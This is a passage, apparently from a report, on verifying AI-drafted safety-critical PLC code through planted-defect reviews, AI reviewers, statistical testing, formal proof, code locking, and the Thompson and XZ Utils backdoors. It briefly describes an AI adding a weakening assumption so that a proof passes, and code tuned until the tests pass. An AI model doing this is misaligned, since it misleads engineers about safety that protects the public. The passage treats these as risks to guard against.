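A company can estimate a reviewer's detection rate by planting known defects in a copy of the program and not telling the reviewer how many there are. If the reviewer finds 16 out of 20, the estimated detection rate is 80%. If the reviewer also finds four real defects, and these are about as hard to find as the planted ones, then the four are about 80% of the real total. The total is therefore about five, and one real defect probably remains.

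*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) shows how to do this carefully, though with AI reviewers and scientific code. The researchers planted 65 defects and prepared 69 harmless changes as controls. Automatic checks stopped some of the defects, and 47 reached the reviewer. Depending on the model, the reviewer caught 31 to 46 of these and rejected 0 to 40 of the harmless changes. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most harmless changes, so without the controls, the model that rejected changes most readily would have looked like the best reviewer. The researchers also checked the reasons for each rejection. In the main run, two of the reviewer's 46 rejections of defective changes were for something other than the planted defect.

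Planted defects have to resemble the ones that occur in practice. An engineer at the gas company could easily change "two or more" to "exactly two", or a limit of 4 bar to 5. Missing requirements are harder to plant, so the company should also remove things, such as the check for a broken wire or the rule that keeps the valve shut after a power cut. Otherwise it will measure only how well its reviewers find wrong lines and won't learn how well they notice missing ones.

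Planting only a few defects limits what the company can conclude. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. To be 95% confident that a reviewer catches at least 99% of defects, the company would have to plant 299 and see the reviewer find them all. That is about one defect per line of the gas station's program, so a single review of that program could not establish such a rate. The company would have to spread the defects over dozens of programs and hope that the reviewer's performance stayed the same. In the calculation on origin, the code's origin stops mattering much only when the detection rate is near 99%, and few companies will ever be able to demonstrate a rate that high.

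### Comparing two reviewers

Two people can also review the same program separately and compare their findings to estimate how many defects it contains. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish are in a second catch.

Suppose Ana finds 12 defects, Ben finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. Ben found 8 of Ana's 12, or two-thirds. If he found two-thirds of all the defects, his 10 imply a total of 15:

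estimated total = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different defects, so one is still unfound. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If only 6 defects were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20, and four would be unfound.

The method assumes that Ana's finding a defect makes Ben no more likely to find it. In practice, some defects are easy for everybody and others are hard for everybody. Suppose that the program really contains 20 defects. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of the 10 easy ones, and a 10% chance of finding each of the 10 hard ones:

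| | Easy defects | Hard defects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really there | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Each reviewer finds, on average | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Both find, on average | 8.1 | 0.1 | 8.2 |

The estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12. The reviewers have found about 12 different defects between them, so they seem to have found nearly everything, but about eight defects remain. The hard defects barely affect the estimate because few of them appear on either list. A defect that neither reviewer could see, such as a wrong pressure in the document they both rely on, doesn't affect it at all.

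The estimate is therefore usually too low, and it falls further when something steers the reviewers to the same places. If Ana and Ben start from the same AI review, their lists will overlap more, and the company will conclude that few defects remain. Reviewers should work separately and preferably have different backgrounds, for example a PLC programmer and a process engineer who knows the pipes.

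If both reviewers find nothing, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and gives no estimate. A certifier with two clean reports can't use the formula to judge whether the program is sound or the reviewers are poor at finding defects, and would need to know how many planted defects the reviewers catch.

### The argument for ending human review

*The End of Code Review*, a June 2026 position paper by Martin Monperrus, argues that AI agents should replace most human reviewers. It presents no new data. Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, also worked on the N-version study with coding agents.

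Monperrus thinks that having AI write code and people review it is a dead end. Traditional review relied on one person checking another's work, but a language model can produce hundreds of lines that look right and fit together yet contain subtle errors a reviewer is unlikely to catch. Checking such code properly takes so much effort that reviewers approve it because it looks fine and the tests pass, which makes the assurance "illusory". AI also produces code faster than people can read it, so the queue grows and reviewers hurry even more.

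Monperrus then argues that agents can meet every stated goal of review at lower cost. They don't get tired, and they can read the whole program, its history and its tests, run the code, and repair the defects they find. Developers at large companies spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and the benefit of that time shrinks as agents improve. Monperrus concludes that an independent agent should review what another agent writes, and that people should step in only when the agents are unsure or the stakes are high.

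The paper makes an exception for high-risk changes, new designs and "regulated code paths where a named human must bear legal accountability". This exception would normally cover an overpressure trip that protects a town. But regulated cases keep a person involved because someone has to answer for the decision. If Monperrus is right that people can't find the errors, an engineer who signs for the gas station's program takes responsibility for it without making it safer.

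The experiments support part of the argument. Kaufman and Murali's programmers missed half of the wrong assertions and felt just as sure of themselves, which is close to the false assurance that Monperrus describes. But in the calculation on origin, a review that catches half the defects still cuts the chance of a defect from 50% to 33%, or from 5% to 2.6%. At Darlington, people who had to write down what the code did found discrepancies that years of testing had missed. The argument is therefore stronger against quick reading on a screen than against slow, structured inspection.

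The argument also applies to code written by people. Monperrus bases the claim that reviewers miss deep errors on a Microsoft paper from 2015, when people wrote the code. If reviewers miss such errors no matter who or what wrote the code, that supports the view that human review gives little assurance in general.

### What AI reviewers find and miss

Yang and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, collected 1,000 real bugs from open-source projects and traced each one to the change that introduced it. They then gave that change to AI reviewers without indicating that it contained a bug. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. The best model five months earlier identified 47.7%, and newer models have been released since the study, so the current figure is probably higher. Half of the bugs had passed human review, and Claude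 Opus 5 caught 64% of those. A gas company that refused to use an AI reviewer would give up a real chance of catching what its engineers miss.

But the models did up to 25.5 percentage points worse on 800 bugs from Microsoft's own code. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, and more required knowledge of the surrounding system. Reviewing protection code also requires this knowledge, because whether a line is right often depends on the pipes and wires.

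Other tests gave lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the strongest systems found about a third of the known defects. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang gave three newer Claude models 90 AI-written changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. All the changes had passed the usual tests, but stricter checks showed that 55 were wrong. The models could write and run their own tests, but Claude Opus 5.5 still accepted 45% of the wrong changes at the highest of three effort settings, and no other model or setting did better.

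That result probably makes the models look weaker than they are. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the missing behaviour, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that makes a tool for this kind of review. But the selection of changes resembles the certifier's problem, since the gas station's draft also passed all its tests before review.

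AI reviewers show something like automation bias too. In one of Yang's cases, a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do, but the code did something else, and every model approved it. If the gas station's draft includes the comment "rejects invalid sensor readings", an AI reviewer may accept it without checking what happens at zero milliamps. A company can remove the comments before the review and see whether the verdict changes.

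Reviewers can also miss bugs that depend on unstated knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which each function had one planted bug that violated only the conventions of a trade. Detection ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was. In one function, which estimated interest rates between known points, the reviewer complained about the sorting of the data in all five runs and declared the wrong formula correct. A good model will probably know that 0 milliamps means a broken wire, because the rule is in many textbooks, but no textbook gives the pressure that a particular town's old iron pipes can take.

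### Whether AI reviewers share the author's blind spots

Monperrus concedes that a model may fail to notice the kinds of mistake it tends to make. A developer in Dorner's survey had the same worry about using AI both to write and to review code: "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it".

The evidence on AI review of AI-written code is mixed. For *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 pieces of AI-written code that they had proved vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for security. The models flagged 70 of them (79%), so a model can often identify its own mistake when asked. However, all 89 were vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that AI judges were more likely to overrate AI-written code than human-written code.

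Monperrus proposes to solve the problem by requiring several agents, preferably based on different models, to all approve a change. Yang and colleagues tested something similar. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol caught about 57% of the open-source bugs. Combining three reviews by the same model raised this to 61%, and combining reviews by three different models raised it to 60%. If the three models had missed bugs independently, at least one of them would have caught about 92%. Part of the shortfall may come from the step that merged the three reviews into one list, but the models probably missed many of the same bugs. Claude Opus 5, which wasn't included in these combinations, did better alone than any of them.

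Better models may not solve this. Kim and colleagues found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer or share a basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. These findings come from general test questions, so they are only indirect evidence about code review. If the pattern holds for code review, each new generation of AI reviewers will miss fewer defects, but a second AI reviewer will add less to what the first one finds.

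The code's origin also matters when the reviewer is an AI instead of an engineer. At its best setting in Shen's test, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 55% of the wrong changes. If the gas station's program came from a source that leaves a critical defect half the time, the program would still have a 31% chance of containing one after such a reviewer found nothing. If the source left one 5% of the time, the chance would be 2.3%.

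People and AI reviewers seem to miss different things, so the gas company should use both. Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and AI reviewers at spotting severe bugs. They recommend that an accountable person make the final decision on important changes. The engineer should finish reading the code and write down any concerns before opening the AI's report. The AI reviewer should come from a different developer than the model that wrote the code. The company should also test both reviewers on planted defects, including a missing check for a broken wire, before it relies on a clean report from either.

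## What tests and proofs add to a human reading

If an engineer and an AI reviewer both find no defects in the 300 lines, the gas company has two opinions about the same code. It can also search the code with a tool, run the program through thousands of simulated emergencies, or have a computer prove that the valve always shuts when it should. These methods catch different defects, and they differ in how much a certifier still needs to know about where the code came from.

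### Searching the code without running it

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They look for constructions that are mistakes in almost any program, such as a division by zero, a line that can never run, or a variable that the program reads before storing anything in it.

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, reports that a tool set to look for eight kinds of defect flagged 2,462 possible defects in 165,785 lines of a mature, widely used process-automation system, or about 15 per thousand lines. These were initial results, and someone has to sort such findings into real defects and false alarms. At that rate, the tool would flag four or five in the gas station's program, few enough for an engineer to investigate each one.

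Static analysis can also have a more modest purpose. When Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2003) assessed existing software for a new safety application, they used static analysis mainly to check the code's structural integrity. They combined it with stress tests, an assessment of the compiler and a study of how the software had behaved in service.

Neither defect in the gas station's draft would appear on a list of such findings. The comparison `votes = 2` and the replacement of a negative pressure with zero are both legal code. They are wrong only because of the requirements and the wiring, which aren't in the code.

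### What test coverage measures

Coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests exercises. It is easy to measure and easy to misread. Take the AI's draft of the pressure vote, which shuts the valve when exactly two sensors read high instead of two or more, and run it for three scans:

| Scan | Sensors above 4 bar | Reset button | Required | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | Not pressed | Shut | Shut |
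| 2 | Third only | Pressed | Open | Open |
| 3 | None | Not pressed | No change | No change |

These three scans execute every line and take both branches of every IF, so a coverage tool would report 100%. All three pass despite the defect.

For the most critical aircraft software, the aviation industry uses a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The draft reopens the valve if somebody has pressed reset and `votes < 2`. To show that the second condition matters, a tester has to press reset when the count is at least two. The program skips that line when the count is exactly two, so the count has to be three. This test exposes the defect if the valve is open at the start, because the valve then stays open, but it passes if an earlier test left the valve shut.

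Low test coverage is a useful warning because it means the tests didn't run part of the program. High coverage is weaker evidence, particularly now that an AI can write tests with 100% coverage in minutes. It also can't reveal missing code, such as the absent check for a broken wire, because coverage only measures lines that exist.

### How many clean tests are enough

Statistical testing has a different aim, which is to estimate how often the program will fail. Suppose it would fail in a share p of the emergencies it will meet in service, and a tester draws emergencies at random from the same mix. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a program this bad to have at most a 1% chance of getting through:

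(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p).

The hazard study set a pfd target of 0.005 for the gas station's program. The formula gives 918.7 for that target, so the program has to pass 919 tests without a failure.

| pfd to demonstrate | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 228 | 4 hours |
| 0.005 | 919 | 15 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 4,603 | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,050 | 32 days |

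In its 2008 guide for inspectors, ONR rounds the last figure up to about 50,000. In the current edition, ONR "highly" recommends statistical testing and generally expects a confidence level of 95 to 99%. At 95%, the gas station would need 598 tests. But the target of 0.005 also has to cover the sensors, the PLC and the valve. If the company allows the code a tenth of that target, the number of tests for 99% confidence rises to about 9,200, which would take between six and seven days.

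The 99% describes the test, which a program with a pfd of 0.005 or worse would fail at least 99 times out of 100. The chance that this program is good enough also depends on what share of its source's programs are bad. If half of a source's programs had a pfd of 0.005 and the rest never failed, a program that passed would have a 1.0% chance of being bad. If 5% were bad, the chance would be 0.05%.

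So the code's origin still counts after statistical testing, but much less than after a typical review. Few companies could ever show that a human reviewer catches 99% of critical defects, whereas 919 tests have at least a 99% chance of catching any defect that would prevent the trip in at least one emergency out of 200. A defect that prevented it in one emergency out of 50 would have less than a one in 100 million chance of going undetected. But the tests would miss a defect that prevented it in only one emergency out of 1,000 about 40% of the time.

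AI makes it easy to spoil this arithmetic. Suppose a model writes 100 drafts, each with a pfd of 0.005, and the company keeps whichever one passes. Each draft has a 1% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

The same thing happens more slowly if the model sees which tests failed and adjusts the code until they pass. The company should choose and freeze one draft before drawing test emergencies that the model has never seen.

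### The conditions behind the number

*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) explains the conditions IEC 61508 attaches to such tests. The standard requires more than 100 tests with no failures. The tests must use a realistic mix of demands and not influence one another, and there must be a reliable way to detect a failure.

The realistic mix of inputs is the hardest to achieve. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, point out that a simulator must produce inputs that the plant could produce, and produce them as often as the plant would. A case study submitted to REF 2021, an assessment of research at UK universities, similarly reports that the difficulty lay in developing random models of events such as reactor accidents, and new ways of defining a test,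 rather than in the statistics.

At the gas station, the regulating valve might open suddenly or slowly, in summer or in winter. The power supply that all three sensors share is dead 2.5% of the time, so about 23 of the 919 tests should begin with every sensor at zero milliamps. Those tests would make the AI's draft fail and reveal the missing check. But if the simulator's builder also forgot that power supplies fail, the draft can pass all 919 tests.

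Independent tests are easier to run on a protection system, because it restarts from the same state after each trip. Testers can therefore run centuries' worth of emergencies in a few days. This works only if the program behaves the same however long it has been running. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds wraps around to zero after about 50 days, and a program that mishandles this would pass every one-minute test.

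Deciding whether the code passed a test is simple for a reactor, since every simulated accident should end in a trip. For the gas station, the test has to compare the valve's position with the pressure in the simulated pipe. If it uses the sensor readings instead, it will count an open valve as correct when two sensors are dead. Finding unnecessary trips takes separate tests in which the pressure stays normal and the valve should stay open.

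Finally, the result applies only to the version tested. If one test fails, engineers correct the program and start testing again from zero. According to Littlewood and colleagues, even a small correction requires a full restart because the logic of software is discontinuous, so the effect of a change is much harder to predict than in a mechanical system.

### One failure in a billion hours

For software in constant use, such as an aircraft's flight controls, engineers limit failures per hour instead of failures per demand. The usual limit for a failure that would destroy an airliner is 10⁻⁹ an hour. By the same reasoning, showing with 99% confidence that the software meets this limit would take 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 525,000 years. If 10,000 computers ran the software at once, the test would still take more than 50 years.

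Butler and Finelli, the NASA researchers who warned against assuming that separately written programs fail independently, built their case on calculations of this kind. They also rejected the shortcut of tracking how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and extrapolating the curve. The remaining bugs cause failures so rarely that measuring their effect takes about as long as the original test. The gas station's trip is still worth testing, because its target is much more modest.

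Testing two programs separately and multiplying the results doesn't help either. Suppose the trip program and an AI-drafted backup each pass 919 tests. If they failed independently, their joint pfd would be at most 0.005 × 0.005 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Bishop and Povyakalo work out what the tests support without that assumption. A fault that disabled both programs would have had 919 + 919 = 1,838 chances to appear, so the joint pfd is at most

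ln(100) / 1,838 = 0.0025,

with 99% confidence. This is a hundred times weaker than the multiplied figure. It is the worst case, but the experiments with separately written programs show that shared faults are common enough to take seriously.

### The reactor protection software at Sizewell B

Nuclear Electric, which built the Sizewell B reactor, had the finished software of the reactor's computer-based protection system analysed and tested. Westinghouse, the reactor's American designer, had supplied the software. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System Software* (Ward, 1993) describes the analysis. Ward worked for TA Consultancy Services, the firm then responsible for a tool called MALPAS.

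MALPAS is a code analysis tool that began in a British military research laboratory. Analysts translate the program into the tool's own simple language, and the tool then examines it in stages. It maps the routes through the code and flags lines that no route reaches. It also finds variables that the program reads before setting them, and lists the inputs that can affect each output. If the gas station's third pressure sensor were missing from the list for the valve, an analyst would know at once that something was wrong.

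The later stages are more powerful. For each route through the code, MALPAS works out the outputs in terms of the inputs, as the analysts at Darlington did by hand. In the last stage, which is a form of mathematical proof, analysts can write down what must be true before and after a section of code. The tool then checks whether the code always meets that specification and shows the conditions under which it doesn't.

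ONR's 2008 guide, citing the regulator's experience at Sizewell B, says that an independent search of such software should find "no significant number of errors". If it finds many, the company must not only correct them but also look for similar errors throughout the production process and then repeat enough of the checks. Sizewell B went into service in 1995 with its computer-based system, so the regulator evidently accepted the system despite whatever MALPAS found.

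MALPAS analysed the program's text, but a reactor also depends on the equipment that runs the program. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a plan to test a representative set of the protection equipment, using a test rig developed by Rolls-Royce and Associates. Running the equipment also tests the compiler's output, the processor and the timing, which source code analysis largely leaves out.

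According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the final version went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. The formula requires 4,603 demands without a failure, and 5,000 without a failure put the pfd at no more than 0.00092 at the same confidence. The tests used only one of the system's four divisions, so they couldn't expose a fault in the vote among the divisions.

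The two checks complement each other, because MALPAS can cover every possible input but analyses only the source code, and the test rig ran the actual equipment through just 5,000 cases. British nuclear operators still use both methods. EDF Energy (2024) lists static analysis and black-box testing, which ignores how the code works inside, among its options for independent confidence building. This is the regulator's term for thorough checks by people independent of the software's makers. Atkins is to apply MALPAS to the reactor protection software at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset. Atkins expects this to be the largest proof ever completed with the tool.

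### Proving the pressure vote

For the gas station, the most important property takes two lines:

```
(P1 > 4 AND P2 > 4) OR (P1 > 4 AND P3 > 4) OR (P2 > 4 AND P3 > 4)
    IMPLIES ValveShut
```

The property has to hold at the end of every scan. A proof tool looks for any combination of inputs and stored values that would violate it. In the AI's draft, the tool would immediately find a violation when all three sensors read 5 bar and the valve was already open.

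Suppose an engineer changes `votes = 2` to `votes >= 2`. The proof is now short. If two sensors read above 4 bar, at least two of the three counting lines add one to the count. No line subtracts from it, so the count is at least two, and the program takes the first branch, which shuts the valve.

The argument doesn't depend on any particular pressure above 4 bar, so it covers all of them. Testing could not cover every case. If each sensor reading is a 16-bit number, three readings have about 280 trillion combinations, and trying them all at a million a second would take nine years.

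The argument also doesn't depend on who wrote the program. If the proof is sound, a program that breaks the property can't pass, however often its source makes this mistake. This is the one case in which the detection rate is 100%. TrustInSoft's remark that mathematical tools "do not care who wrote the code" is therefore correct, but only for the property proved.

But the following program also satisfies the property:

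```
ValveShut := TRUE;
```

A program that shuts the valve on the first scan and never opens it again satisfies the property that the valve is shut whenever two or more sensors read high. To rule out this program, an engineer has to add a second property, that an open valve stays open while fewer than two sensors read high. The engineer also needs a third property to define when a reset may reopen the valve.

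A program can be proved to satisfy all three properties and still have the broken-wire defect. With two wires broken, at most one sensor can read above 4 bar, so the first property does not apply and the second requires the valve to stay open even as the pressure in the pipe rises.

### The FORGE experiments

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (June 2026) tested proof on AI-written programs. Their system, FORGE, has Claude Opus 4.8 write a controller in a restricted form of Java, a general-purpose language. FORGE then extracts mathematical models from the code and checks them with three proof tools. When a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction for correcting the code, and the AI tries again.

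The tools check different properties. Dafny checks each change of operating mode against a contract, for example that the program enters the right mode whenever the condition for the change holds. FDR4 checks that the controller can't get stuck or fall into an endless loop of internal steps. Isabelle checks that at least one operation is available in every mode and that certain facts about the stored values stay true.

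| Controller | Requirements | Lines of Java | Drafts needed, in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ground robot | 23 | 221 | 2 |
| Safety controller for an underwater vehicle | 51 | 613 | 2 to 3 |
| Robot that searches for a chemical leak | 81 | 618 | 2 to 3 |

All 15 runs ended with a program that passed every check, and the tools took less than 15 minutes per run. The underwater controller is most like the gas station's trip because it overrides the operator when a collision is near.

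Without feedback, none of 30 first drafts passed. This figure makes the AI's logic look worse than it was, because 11 drafts didn't compile and all ten for the ground robot used a word reserved by the proof tools. A more informative comparison comes from 15 further runs, in which the AI received only the errors from compiling the code and extracting the models, and stopped once those were gone. Every resulting program still failed at least one proof tool.

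A failed proof doesn't always mean a dangerous program. The leak-searching robot has a final mode in which it does nothing, and at first the code for that mode was empty. Two of the tools accepted this harmless code, but Isabelle rejected it because no operation was available in that mode. FORGE then prompted the AI to add a step that does nothing.

A passed proof can also mean very little. Some of the properties FORGE originally generated were just the word "true", which any program satisfies, so the first draft would have passed immediately. Wei and colleagues strengthened the properties and added a check for empty ones.

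The largest gap is that nobody has proved that a model always means the same as the Java code it came from. The tools prove facts about the models, so a mistake in the translation could hide a mistake in the code. Wei and colleagues therefore describe the output as evidence for an engineer to review, and say it should not be "trusted unexamined".

### The Scania trucks

*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, published in May 2026, avoids that step because its main proof tool works directly on the C code. The study used two modules from Scania trucks, one that warns the driver when the power-steering fluid runs low and one that blocks the gearbox valves when shifting could make the engine overspeed. The tool had to prove that each module met a mathematical contract for its behaviour and was free of run-time errors such as numerical overflow.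 The researchers then had two AI models write the same modules.

| Version | Gearbox module | Steering-fluid module |
|---|---|---|
| Scania's engineers | Proved in 15 seconds | Proved in 8 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an interface description | Proved in 9 seconds | No proof within 600 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without one | Proved in 8 seconds | No proof within 600 seconds |
| GPT-4o, with an interface description | Proved in 18 seconds | No proof within 600 seconds |

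For the steering-fluid module, the tool split the proof for Scania's version into 80 smaller statements and proved them all. It ran out of time on the AI versions, but that doesn't show they were wrong, because a tool can also fail to prove a correct program when the code is longer or lacks intermediate statements to guide it. Greater length might explain the result for Claude's two versions, which had 179 and 183 lines against 88 for Scania's, but not for GPT-4o's, which had 83.

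The comparison also favoured the engineers' code. The written requirements for the steering-fluid module were poor, so the researchers resolved gaps and ambiguities by studying Scania's existing program, then made sure that it satisfied the contracts. The AI models had no such program to consult, so the contracts may include conventions that Scania's engineers take for granted but the models were never told about.

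A mistake in Scania's program could have entered the contract in the same way, and the tool would then have proved that the program satisfied a contract containing that mistake. The plan at Darlington was meant to avoid this risk.

To a certifier, an unproved program just lacks this piece of evidence. The gas company could ask the AI for a simpler version, add the missing intermediate statements, or rely on statistical testing for that part. The trials were few and the models are no longer the best available, so the table is weak evidence of how often a current model's code would be provable.

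### What people still have to judge

Someone has to decide whether the property is the right one, and this can take longer than reading the code. At Scania, writing the specifications for each module and getting the existing program to satisfy them took about two person-weeks. The behavioural contracts for the steering-fluid module and the functions it calls were 236 lines long, nearly three times the length of the program.

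At the gas station, the engineers who did the hazard analysis should write the properties before they see the AI's draft. They can then test the properties by writing deliberately bad programs, such as one that always keeps the valve shut, one that ignores the third sensor, and one that reopens the valve after a power cut. If a bad program satisfies every property, a property is missing.

Reviewers also have to read a proof's assumptions, since the proof holds only under those conditions. An AI struggling with a proof might add the assumption that each sensor always sends between 4 and 20 milliamps. This makes the proof easier, but it no longer covers a broken wire. A reviewer who reads only the final verdict will miss that added line, which matters more than most of the 300 lines in the program.

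The proof tool could itself have a bug. Under ONR's 2008 guide, companies should justify their trust in every tool used to produce or test the software, and independent assessors should use a different static analyser from the designers', so that a fault in one tool can't affect both sets of results. Running a second proof tool on a program as small as the gas station's would take little extra work.

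A proof about source code also depends on the compiler, which turns that code into the instructions the PLC runs. The guide calls for a validated compiler and the same version throughout. If the company changes versions, it has to retest everything unless it can show that the machine code is the same. Checking that the installed program matches the approved source is a separate task, done as part of locking. The 919 tests on the real PLC can catch some problems that the proof doesn't cover, such as a compiler error that affects common emergencies or a scan that takes too long.

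Even a perfect proof covers only values in the PLC's memory. It establishes that `ValveShut` becomes true, but the valve itself may have rusted open. Somebody still has to go to the station, trigger a trip and check that the valve closes.

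## Locking the code, and what can still change

The review, the 919 tests and the proof all apply to one version of the gas station's program. They justify relying on the shut-off valve only if the PLC runs that version and keeps running it, which locking is meant to guarantee.

### How engineers lock a program

The company first decides what the approved version includes besides the code. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group for users of IEC 61508, publishes a checklist for assessors that also puts the safety analysis, requirements, design documents, test plans and results under version control at every SIL. If AI drafted the code, the company should add the prompts and the model's name and version, because they may be the only record of why a line is there.

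A computer then calculates a cryptographic fingerprint, a number that depends on every bit of the file. SHA-256, a common method, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results. If somebody changes the trip limit from 4.0 to 4.1 bar, about half of the fingerprint's 256 bits change. An ordinary checksum also catches accidental damage, but a saboteur can adjust a file until its checksum matches the original's, which nobody knows how to do with SHA-256.

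An intruder who can replace both the program and the recorded fingerprint would still go unnoticed. The person who approves the program therefore signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If an AI agent can edit files and run commands on the programmers' computers, the secret key should be kept off those computers.

The company also restricts who can write to the PLC, for example with a physical key switch. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, requires read-only memory for a reactor's most important safety systems, so that neither a person nor a software malfunction can change the program while it runs. The document is a common position of eleven regulators and technical bodies from nine countries.

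The last item is a build record, which lists the source code, compiler, settings and libraries used to produce the installed file. The Regulator Task Force wants these items audited before anyone loads the program, and a check afterwards that the loaded copy is intact.

These precautions prevent some ordinary accidents. Suppose a PLC breaks down, and a technician programs the replacement from a laptop that still holds the draft without the zero-milliamp check. The station would run normally, but comparing fingerprints would expose the mistake in seconds.

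A match proves that the installed file is the approved file, but it doesn't make that file more likely to be correct. If the review left a 16.7% chance of a critical defect, the locked program still has that chance, and so do the identical copies at the company's other stations.

### From the source code to the memory chip

Reviewers read source code, but the PLC runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it. Comparing the two files' fingerprints can't show whether the compiler translated the code correctly, because the files differ even when it did.

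Nuclear Electric addressed this problem at Sizewell B, where the protection program was stored in PROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. In *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents* (1993), Pavey and Winsborrow, who worked for the company, identify the tools that translate source code into binary as a possible source of errors. They outline a highly automated technique for showing that the binary code in the chips is equivalent to the source code.

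In one method of comparison that ONR describes, a tool turns the machine code back into readable instructions, and engineers translate these into a form that lets them prove the two versions are equivalent. ONR expects this kind of check for its class 1 systems, roughly SIL 3 and 4, as a precaution against "erroneous or unwanted code". The gas station's trip is only SIL 2, but checking 300 lines would take little work.

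A company can also validate the compiler by testing it on many programs. ONR lists compiler validation among the independent checks for the protection system of the UK EPR, the reactor design used at Hinkley Point C. Validation gives general confidence in the compiler, whereas the comparison at Sizewell B covered the particular program that would protect the reactor.

Neither check shows that the source code is correct. The Independent reported on a letter from software specialists worried about Sizewell B's 100,000-line program. They saw gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, and a perfect match between the source code and the chips would not have closed them.

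### Thompson's compiler

Someone can also deliberately make a compiler add code to the programs it compiles. Thompson (1984), a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how to do this in three steps in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

1. Thompson altered a compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program. Whenever it compiled that program, it added a second password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this.
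2. He added a second alteration, which recognised the source code of the compiler itself. Whenever the altered compiler compiled a new compiler, it inserted both alterations.
3. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both alterations from the source code. The installed compiler would put them back every time somebody used it to build a new one.

After the third step, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean, but the second password still works. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code, and suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote it. The same trick works in an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, where it is harder to find.

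The argument applies to both human and AI code, since the attack doesn't depend on who wrote the login program. It is strongest against a reviewer who reads only source code. A comparison like the one at Sizewell B should expose the extra password if the tool that reads the machine code hasn't been tampered with. The company then has to trust that tool, which is less risky if the tool and the compiler come from different makers.

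### XZ Utils

In 2024, somebody exploited a simpler gap, between the source code the public could inspect and the package people built. XZ Utils is compression software that many Linux systems include. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that releases 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. One part of the backdoor was only in the release packages, while other files it needed were disguised in the public repository.

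Freund found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were using a lot of processor time and that a tool for detecting memory errors was reporting errors, rather than by reviewing code. In his measurements, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Checking the download's fingerprint would not have helped, because the official release contained the backdoor.

### Reproducible builds

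Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different files, because the compiler may store the time or a folder name in its output. Developers make a build reproducible by removing such differences, so the same source code always gives an identical file. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare fingerprints. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, explains that this lets several independent parties agree on whether somebody has tampered with a build.

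The practice is becoming normal for some general-purpose software. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, "must ship reproducible packages". Debian now automatically holds back new packages that can't be reproduced and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Gevers (2026), who wrote the announcement, said in a reply that there would be exceptions. Reproducible Builds describes a service that tries to rebuild the packages Debian officially distributes.

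At the gas company, two engineers could build the trip program on separate computers. If their files match, a fault or an intruder on one computer probably hasn't changed the result. This works only if the PLC maker's software gives identical output each time, which the company should check before it buys the PLC.

Both engineers must start from the source code that the reviewers read. Anyone who rebuilt XZ Utils from the release package could have reproduced the backdoor. The engineers must also consider the compiler, because two copies of Thompson's compiler would produce the same bad file. If a second, unrelated compiler exists, they can check the suspect one with a technique called diverse double-compiling. They use the second compiler to build the suspect compiler from its source code, use the result to compile that same source again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler.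 This requires the suspect compiler's source code, which PLC makers seldom publish.

### Ariane 5: the same code on a different rocket

Suppose all these checks succeed, and the PLC runs exactly what the reviewers approved. The program can still become unsafe if its surroundings change.

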